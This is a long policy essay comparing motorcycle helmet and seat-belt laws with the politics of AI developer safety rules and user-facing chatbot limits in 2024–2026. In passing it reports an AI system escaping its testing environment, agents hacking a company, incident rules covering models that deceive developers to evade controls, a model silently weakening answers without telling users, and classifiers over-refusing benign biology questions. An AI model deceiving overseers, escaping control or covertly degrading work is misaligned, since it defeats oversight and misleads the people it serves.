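The better figure depends on the question. A hospital planner needs the total number of extra deaths, including those from extra riding. Someone deciding whether to wear a helmet wants the risk of a given ride. A libertarian could count the extra riding as a benefit of repeal, since people are again doing something they enjoy and had given up because of the law.

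Extra riding does not explain everything, though. Lee's own study covers only motorcyclists who crashed, 13,610 of them between 2002 and 2008, so the number of other riders on the road does not affect its results. Their average risk of death was 21.3% lower under a universal law. However, Lee compared different states in the same years rather than the same states before and after a law changed. He also estimates that riders who wore helmets because of the law travelled 6 mph slower. This contradicts the old claim that helmets make people reckless, but 6 mph is a large difference to attribute to a helmet, and other differences between the states may explain part of both results.

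Extra riding should increase injuries to every part of the body, so Pennsylvania's data on head injuries provide another check. Mertz and Weiss (2008), in *Changes in Motorcycle-Related Head Injury Deaths, Hospitalizations, and Hospital Charges*, found that after the repeal, helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 82% to 58% and deaths from head injuries rose by 66%. Motorcyclist deaths overall rose less, by 53%, although the two figures cover slightly different years.

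Data on helmet use also allow an estimate of how much repeal would raise deaths if people rode no more than before. *Donorcycles* (Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Moore, 2010) puts helmet use at about 98% in states with universal laws and 54% elsewhere. It also cites a comparison of drivers and passengers on the same motorcycle, in which a helmet reduced the risk of death by 34%. In 100 crashes that would each kill a rider without a helmet, about 67 riders would die if 98 wore helmets and about 82 would die if 54 did, an increase of 22%. This assumes that the riders who stop wearing helmets are otherwise typical. But the increase is larger than the 12% Houston and Richardson found, so extra riding is not needed to explain their result.

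Studies based on vehicle miles answer the objection less well than they appear to. Fowles and Loeb used deaths per billion vehicle miles from 1980 to 2010 and found that universal laws reduced deaths more than partial ones did. In Texas, deaths per vehicle mile rose by about 25% in the ten years after the 1997 repeal, according to the Clinton School's *Professors Study Texas Helmet Law*. If the mileage covers all traffic, as state figures usually do, it hardly changes when motorcyclists ride more. The Texas figure also has no comparison group, and motorcyclist deaths more than doubled nationally in that decade.

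### How large is the effect?

Reason accepts that helmet laws save lives but argues that they do not save many. Houston and Richardson estimate that universal laws in the 31 states without them would have prevented 135 deaths (5.8%) in 2004, or about four per state.

The arithmetic is correct, but Houston and Richardson's estimate is among the lower ones. The average reduction in deaths across the studies Lee collected is 22.4%, which is higher partly because some of them count deaths from extra riding. IIHS attributes more than 22,000 deaths between 1976 and 2022 to the lack of universal helmet laws. That is about 11% of all motorcyclists killed, or roughly 470 deaths a year. These are a small share of all road deaths mainly because few Americans ride motorcycles.

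Helmet laws protect riders partly at the expense of people who need organ transplants. A rider who dies of a head injury often has healthy organs, and Dickert-Conlin and colleagues found that repeals increased organ donations from road deaths by about 10%. Nearly all of the increase was among men, who make up some 90% of motorcyclists killed, and donations after other kinds of death did not change, so the repeals probably caused the increase. They estimate that each death of a rider without a helmet saves as many as 0.33 people on transplant waiting lists. Nobody campaigns for repeal on this ground, but it complicates the social-cost argument for helmet laws, which leaves out such benefits.

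Hospital bills support that argument a little better. In 73,759 crashes across 11 states, Olsen and colleagues found a median inpatient charge of $31,506 in states with partial laws and $25,949 in states with universal ones. Patients who were uninsured, paid for themselves or were covered by public programmes made up 34% of inpatients under partial laws and 29% under universal laws. So private insurance covered most patients in both groups, and other policyholders bore much of the cost.

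### Seat belts

Seat belt laws affect far more people. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* studied all the states from 1983 to 1997 and estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saves 136 lives a year. By these estimates, that is as many lives as 31 new universal helmet laws would have saved in 2004.

People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make seat belts look useless or even harmful. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that followed from new laws. Laws with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and laws with primary enforcement raised it by about 22. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536.

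They also tested the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that people who feel safer drive less carefully and endanger others. If he were right, a belt law would protect drivers but harm other people. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not rise significantly with belt use.

The gain from primary enforcement seems to have shrunk since then. Sam Harper and Erin Strumpf of McGill University studied the years 2000 to 2014 and found that states which switched from secondary to primary enforcement had only 0.22 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than states that did not. The Journalist's Resource summary of their 2017 study calls this almost no impact. If the difference is real, it would still mean about 13 fewer deaths a year in a state of six million. Safer cars and roads may partly explain the smaller gain. Belt use had also risen from about 71% in 2000 to 90% in 2016, so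 there were fewer people left whose behaviour a tougher law could change.

### Which states have universal helmet laws

Universal helmet laws did not spread as evidence on deaths accumulated, so deaths do not decide whether states adopt them. In *Motorcycle helmet laws in the United States from 1990 to 2005*, Homer and French (2009) used industry, political, economic and demographic data for the 48 contiguous states to test what predicts these laws. They single out political climate and ideology as important, and do not give the same prominence to any industry, economic or demographic factor.

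This is the best evidence that helmet laws follow state politics, but few states changed their laws during the period, so the results must depend heavily on differences between states that had a universal law throughout and states that never had one in those years. These differences may show which kinds of state kept their old laws without showing what makes a legislature repeal one.

Many states are also exceptions to the rule of thumb that liberal states protect people from themselves and conservative states do not. In the list of state laws that Stolzenberg and D'Alessio published in 2003, the conservative states of Alabama, Mississippi and Tennessee required helmets for everyone, while the liberal states of Connecticut, Hawaii, Minnesota and Rhode Island exempted adults.

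Comparisons between states also miss the effect of federal incentives, which were probably the strongest influence on helmet laws. The incentives applied to every state at once, so they cannot explain why Alabama differed from Connecticut in a given year. Their effect is clear over time, however. The Congressional Research Service notes that the number of universal helmet laws fell each time Congress withdrew an incentive.

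Law, Noland and Evans (2013) found different predictors internationally in *Factors associated with the enactment of safety belt and motorcycle helmet laws*, which covered 31 countries from 1963 to 2002. Countries were more likely to pass seat belt and helmet laws as they became more democratic, better educated, richer, more stable and more equal. Given this pattern, it is surprising that voters in a rich democracy might regard a helmet law as tyranny.

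### Why the evidence did not prevent repeal

Dickert-Conlin and colleagues call the decline of helmet laws "perhaps surprising" given the strong evidence for them. Ignorance of that evidence is a poor explanation for the decline. By 1983 researchers had estimated that the first wave of repeals raised deaths substantially and cost at least $180 million. In its *Recommendation Regarding Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws* (2014), the Community Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of public health experts, found "strong evidence" for universal laws. Missouri and Nebraska have since ended theirs.

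Part of the answer is that the deaths are hard to see. Statistics can show that a state lost about four more riders than it otherwise would have, but not which four. Their families therefore have no particular reason to blame the legislature, while every rider who dislikes helmets knows that the legislature passed the law. Reason attributes opponents' success partly to these small numbers, which seems right. It also helps opponents that a legislator who wants to vote for repeal can usually find a study like the one from Florida.

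Death rates also cannot settle the disagreement between riders and safety officials. Lee's estimates favour helmet laws, but he points out that they leave out what riders lose by having to wear a helmet. If riders understand the risk and still prefer to go without, he writes, a law probably does more harm than good. If they have come to believe that helmets don't work, a law may give them what they would have chosen with better information. That is soft paternalism, and whether it applies depends on what riders know, which death counts don't measure.

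## The political fight over safety duties for AI developers

Safety duties for AI developers should be difficult to attack as paternalism, because a company that releases a dangerous AI model mostly risks other people's lives, while a motorcyclist without a helmet mostly risks his own. Opponents have still fought these duties hard, mostly on other grounds.

### California and New York

The first major bill was California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations, a scale that only the richest companies could afford. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, take precautions, and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models. ("Frontier"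 models are the most capable ones of their time.)

SB 1047 did not restrict what members of the public could do with AI. Critics said the cost of compliance would fall hardest on start-ups, although few start-ups spend $100 million training a model. They also said fear of lawsuits would deter developers from publishing models for others to download and adapt. Some critics thought the bill was too weak because it relied on companies to assess their own risks.

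OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed the bill. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Democrats were divided too. The Democratic legislature passed the bill, Nancy Pelosi spoke out against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered, which supports covering more models at least as much as it supports covering none.

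A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that dropped the shutdown requirement and relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may not punish employees who report safety concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 is close to the kind of disclosure law that Dworkin did not consider paternalistic.

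New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The signed law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. By June 2026, Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

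The states began with a bill that might have stopped a company from running its model, and ended up with laws that mostly require companies to publish and report information. Seat belt laws also began with a compromise, secondary enforcement, and many states later made them stricter. Some AI companies presumably now fear that AI laws will become stricter too.

### Attempts to override the states

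The industry's main response was federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year pause on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that the country needed a "time out" to discuss AI at the federal level, and that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

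In the Senate, Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas agreed on a shorter pause on state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, called it "just another giveaway" to the industry and said it would do nothing to protect children or consumers (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and forced a vote on removing the pause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* that the pause had shrunk to five years by then, though other accounts still give its length as ten years.

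This vote is weak evidence of support for developer duties, though supporters of AI regulation often cite it. The pause would have affected many kinds of state laws, including those on children's safety and faked images. A senator could vote to save those laws without having an opinion on frontier models. The margin also makes opposition to the pause look stronger than it was, since Cruz himself voted to remove the pause once it was certain to fail.

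Republican leaders tried again that November to block state enforcement of AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump publicly urged them on. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), the left wing of the House Democrats, formally opposed the idea, citing inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption, according to the AI newsletter Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

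After two failed attempts in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The highway-money threat of the 1960s had pressed states to pass safety laws, whereas this one punished states for passing them, and this time the laws' supporters complained that Washington was bullying the states.

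Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way where they conflicted with federal regulation. Neither step displaced any state law by itself.

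The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act covered many kinds of AI, not just frontier models, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. Before any court had ruled, legislators replaced the act with a version based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed in May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. But legislators had already amended the act once before the lawsuits, so they might have weakened it anyway.

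### Washington's own controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, and the administration began to take the dangers of AI more seriously. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a remarkable shift, after months in which officials dismissed such concerns and dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws.

In early June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order asked companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned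 on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

These controls were much stricter than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which had taken a model away from anybody. Like the ignition interlock, they directly affected ordinary customers, who lost access to products they were using. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence of how long the public would tolerate such a rule.

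On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

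In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum. His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's state. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

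House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). White House support was also doubtful, since the administration had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

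On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines these to include the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases in which it deceives its developer to get around controls. Outside auditors, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, would check the companies' work. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill would not affect states' general laws, rules for users or protections for minors.

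On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would leave more power to the states. It proposes "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not yet released the full text. A floor would give the industry little of what it wanted from preemption, because companies would still have to comply with the strictest state's law.

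By early December 2026, Congress had not imposed safety duties on frontier developers or overridden the state laws that did. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. They expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is now possible.

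### The warnings of September 2026

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents had hacked into another company's systems. In early September Anthropic published a report on criminals and foreign groups who had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens, and a former employee said the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. In *Making Sense of AI Dread*, Barrett (2026) describes an ordinary meeting with a congresswoman in suburban New Jersey, where his neighbours asked about machines that improve themselves and take over the world.

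On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of powerful models. Other AI executives also called for regulation. Opponents of developer duties who had been defending the industry could no longer simply say that regulation would hurt companies like Anthropic, because Anthropic was asking for it. Many of them began asking why Anthropic wanted regulation.

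The warnings also made the subject more partisan. President Trump, whose family business has invested heavily in AI, dismissed them as a "HOAX", according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a ban on artificial superintelligence, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called for a classified briefing on the danger. The midterm elections were less than two months away. Megan McArdle of *The Washington Post* warned against letting AI safety become a "political team sport".

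Below the national leaders, the parties were much less united. The Week also quotes a *Politico* article arguing that AI had "scrambled" the usual alliances, because Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah were pressing ahead with state regulation in defiance of Trump. DeSantis had fought school mask mandates in 2021, so he evidently does not like safety rules in general.

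### What opponents say is wrong

The large amount of commentary on AI regulation published between June and October 2026 shows which arguments are in circulation, but not how many people believe them. Columnists write to stand out, and several of the fiercest pieces appeared on sites whose readers are strongly partisan.

The charge of nannying, in the strict sense, is rare in this commentary. Someone making it would have to argue that adults who understand the dangers of a frontier model should be free to accept them. That argument works when riders risk injuring their own heads, but it makes little sense when a stranger designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Unlike the riders' groups, opponents of developer duties can't easily concede the danger and appeal to freedom, so they usually dispute how great the danger is, what the duties would cost, or the motives of the people who want them.

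The industry's own objections are mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because the association expects companies to adopt AI faster without state laws. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, and its estimate covers such laws in general, so it does not measure the cost of SB 53.

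Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that markets discover which ideas work, and that officials who control a technology will end up choosing winners. But his main target is public ownership. Sanders had proposed that the government take half of the large AI companies, and some Trump officials had discussed acquiring shares in them. Thierer says generally applicable regulations would be a more sensible way to deal with the risks, so his essay is a weaker objection to publishing a safety plan than its title suggests.

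The industry also warns that regulation would let China get ahead, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported when the companies were lobbying against rules in California and New York. This argument is also about third-party harm, since the concern is that Americans would be less safe if a rival government had the best models. It is a good reason to worry about a long pause in development, but a much weaker reason to object to incident reports, unless reporting slows companies down a great deal.

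#### Panic

Several conservative writers compared the September warnings with the Covid pandemic. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026) called for a pause on the panic instead of a pause on AI. In *A.I. moral panic demands leadership, not pandering*, Hammer (2026) complained that the industry's leaders were encouraging a moral panic about their own product. The philosopher Kathleen Stock titled her article in the British magazine UnHerd *The cult of AI armageddon* (2026).

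Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues against regulating AI as a single technology, because it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each of these uses. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both said in the same week that the authorities already have the power to punish dangerous conduct.

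Lind overstates how far they agreed. In the post he quotes, Khan wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which is not an argument against new laws. Existing law also applies mainly after somebody has been hurt. That may be enough for a faulty medical device, but it is of little use in an event that kills thousands of people. A model that can help design a weapon can do so whichever industry its customers work in, so regulating AI use by use would leave this danger without an obvious regulator.

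The comparison with Covid does evoke some resentment of paternalism. Readers who remember officials closing schools and requiring masks may expect AI rules to be similar. But the argument itself is that the danger is exaggerated, and someone could believe this without thinking the rules are paternalistic.

#### Capture and censorship

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that covers them to their own advantage. Nick Gillespie made this charge in Reason in June 2026, during the weeks when Anthropic's best models were unavailable. He recalled that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg had offered to help Congress regulate Facebook, while admitting that a large company has the resources to follow new rules and a small one may not. Gillespie thought that consumers would suffer most from AI regulation. Of these objections, his comes closest to defending the user, but he was worried that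 consumers would get a bad deal, not that officials were treating them as children.

In September Mollie Hemingway, of the conservative site The Federalist, made a more partisan version of the charge on Fox News. According to the transcript in LaChance's *Mollie Hemingway* (2026), she said that the top six or seven "AI oligarchs" were aligned with the Democratic Party and wanted regulation to keep smaller competitors out. She said they also wanted to keep control after Trump left office so that they could engage in "ongoing censorship and control". She added that worry about AI was legitimate and that she shared it.

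Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, accused AI companies of paying for the campaign to regulate them. Anthropic had indeed announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But the donation shows only that Anthropic wants regulation, and a company that sincerely feared its own technology might make the same donation.

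Critics on the left suspect the companies too. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argues that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Barrett regards the executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The companies' support for regulation makes Hemingway suspicious of regulation itself, whereas these writers conclude that someone else should write the rules.

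Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) takes the censorship charge furthest. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, objects to proposals to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. It compares the evaluators to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and calls them "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". As evidence, it cites some of their former jobs, their links to government-funded bodies, and the political opinions of the leader of METR, an evaluation group that works with Anthropic. This is very direct political coding, since the article invites readers to judge the audits by the auditors' politics.

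Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, similarly sees an authoritarian movement that has turned philosophical thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. That is a fair criticism of any campaigners who want such surveillance, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act includes it.

Of these objections, the one about censorship comes closest to a charge of paternalism. Disinformation experts were unpopular partly because they seemed to think adults couldn't be trusted to read whatever they liked. But Hemingway and the foundation accuse the AI safety movement of using safety as a cover for power. Paternalism implies good intentions, and these critics don't think the movement has them.

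### How supporters reply

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act emphasise how few companies it would bind. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Florida Republican Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups, and Trahan says it would protect the public from catastrophic risks. Together these points answer the charge of paternalism, because the bill restricts companies and mainly protects people who never agreed to take the risk.

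Revenue thresholds only partly answer the charge of regulatory capture, which is usually that big firms welcome rules small ones cannot afford. SB 53 and the Great American AI Act draft both put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller rivals are exempt from those duties. Gillespie's and Hemingway's argument therefore fits these measures badly.

The capture argument could fit them better in the future. Computing keeps getting cheaper, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of training a model with 10^26 calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A law that relied on that number alone would gradually cover smaller companies. Large companies might also gain from a federal law that imposed light duties and overrode stricter state ones, which is roughly what Carson feared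 from the June draft. Carmakers similarly backed seat belt laws to avoid airbags. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to examine the thresholds and the preemption clause closely, but not to reject every duty that a company supports.

Hemingway also asked why Amodei doesn't slow down, since he controls his own company. David Sacks, the investor whom Trump had made his AI "czar", had said much the same. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to less careful competitors. A rule that binds all of them removes that problem and, like Cornell's rule about which side of the road to drive on, implies nothing about anyone's judgement. An American law, however, does not bind Chinese companies. Amodei acknowledges this in his essay and warns that if China broke an agreement to hold back, it could end up dominating the world.

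Some on the left think these replies concede too much to the companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why private firms should have such power over the human future at all. For critics who question that power, requiring incident reports is a very small demand.

### Who is on each side

The best-funded opponents of state duties are technology investors. Leading the Future is a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It made Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, its main target for 2026. It planned to spend many millions on advertisements against his campaign for Congress, according to Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025). ABATE's members threatened legislators with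 defeat by turning up in person, but the committee could make the same threat with money, without needing many voters who felt strongly about frontier models.

Trade associations oppose state bills one at a time. The CCIA testified against a broad AI bill in Connecticut in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Libertarian writers such as Gillespie often side with the industry on regulation but distrust its biggest companies.

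The laboratories are divided, and some are divided internally. Anthropic supported SB 53 and pays for the campaign for safeguards. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president helps fund the committee against Bores, yet its executives joined the calls for a slowdown in September. Unlike the motorcycle manufacturers, AI companies have taken sides. This gives supporters of developer duties a rich ally, but it also makes the charge of regulatory capture easier to believe.

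The coalition against preemption is much broader than the one for developer duties. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped organise the opposition, so he has an interest in making it sound large. But preemption's repeated defeats in Congress suggest he is roughly right.

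Republicans are split between those who want to free the industry from state regulation, such as Scalise and Trump, and those who distrust the industry or object to Washington overriding state governments, such as Blackburn, DeSantis and Cox. Franklin, Obernolte and Erin Houchin of Indiana have taken a middle position, supporting federal duties for the largest developers and one national standard. Houchin said incidents like an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week should not stay "behind closed doors".

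Democrats mostly agree that the government should regulate AI, but they disagree about who should do it and which danger matters most. Newsom vetoed a bill that his party's legislators had passed, and Trahan's colleagues opposed her draft because it restricted the states. Those who worry about extinction and those who worry about jobs, discrimination or monopoly don't always trust each other. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the FRONTIER Act "not perfect".

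Many members of the coalition joined it to protect children from chatbots or workers from automated decisions, and had no particular interest in whether Anthropic publishes a risk report. These different priorities didn't matter while Congress was trying to block nearly all state AI laws, because every member had something to lose. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state protections for minors and rules for users, so parents' groups might have little reason to fight over the rest. The AI safety organisations would then have fewer allies in defending the duties states place on developers.

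## Limits that AI users meet directly

Most customers don't know whether an AI company has published a safety plan, but they notice when a chatbot refuses a request or asks them to prove their age. Of all AI safety measures, these limits are the most like helmet laws, because they often restrict the same person they protect. Companies imposed most of them before any law required it, so angry users have mostly complained to companies rather than legislators.

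### What users run into

The most familiar limit is a refusal. Companies train their models to decline some requests and attach warnings to some answers. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations for prohibited subjects. A classifier can block an answer or send the request to a different model, usually a weaker or more cautious one. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked.

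Age checks determine which version of a product somebody gets. OpenAI's age prediction system estimates a user's age from account history, including the times of day when the user is active. An adult misclassified as a teenager can send a selfie to an identity-checking company to get the ordinary version back. Companion chatbots have other limits, such as reminders that the user is talking to a machine. A company can also withdraw a model completely, including from people who have built their work or emotional lives around it.

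Refusing to recommend a starvation diet protects the user, and is hard paternalism if the user is an adult who knows the danger. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent protects other people. The user may see the same words in both cases. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, gives "I can't help with that" as the typical reply to a request for erotica, and the same reply would fit a request for nerve agent instructions.

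The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, lists self-harm instructions and advice that helps someone commit violence together as "harmful instructions" (OpenAI, 2025). Its goals also include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A refusal might therefore protect the user, a stranger or OpenAI, and the user often can't tell which. As a result, people can feel patronised by a limit that isn't paternalistic. For example, a toxicology student who is refused information about a poison may conclude that the company thinks she is suicidal, when the filter was meant to stop people from poisoning others.

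### Rules against preaching

AI laboratories know that customers dislike being patronised. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks its instructions by how easily a user can change them. Users cannot override the "root" rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. They can override "guidelines", the lowest level, even implicitly, so a request to talk like a pirate also lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

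A new edition, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, gives the subject more attention. OpenAI warns in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but should then leave the decision to the user. Mill's soft paternalist treats the man at the damaged bridge in roughly the same way.

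Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise tells the model not to lecture people who haven't asked for moral guidance. It also says that if a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should usually favour that person's autonomy, which resembles Mill's harm principle.

Products haven't always followed these principles. In January, OpenAI (2026) promised to deal with "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". In March, the OpenAI release notes described an update with fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats". The companies have a commercial reason to make such changes, since a customer who feels lectured can switch to a rival.

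### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited use of the model in two ways. An older, weaker model would answer requests about dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and the user would see that this had happened. Fable 5 would answer requests about building frontier language models less effectively, without telling the user. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the launch document, in which Anthropic explained that recent models could speed up their own development.

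The outcry was mainly about the hidden limit. According to Fortune (2026), it came from researchers who already disliked Anthropic's secrecy and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised within two days for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop that category of restriction altogether.

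A silently weakened answer caused more anger than a refusal, though it is less coercive because the customer at least gets something. In Cornell's story of the overworked wife, the husband's tricks likewise seem worse than his use of force. But the husband meant to help his wife, whereas Anthropic was not restricting AI researchers for their own good, so the researchers' complaint was about honesty and fair dealing.

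The visible limits have continued, and they are broad. On its help page, Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity work. It does not recommend the models for professional biology or drug development, because the classifiers catch a large fraction of biology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Most people who ask about drug design presumably have peaceful aims, but like a sober driver whose car tests for alcohol, they are restricted because of what somebody else might do.

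### The protests over GPT-4o

The angriest complaints about user choice followed a decision that OpenAI did not present as a safety measure. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed several older ones, including GPT-4o, the previous default for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) says the announcement was in that day's release notes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that some people lost a way of working, and others felt that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

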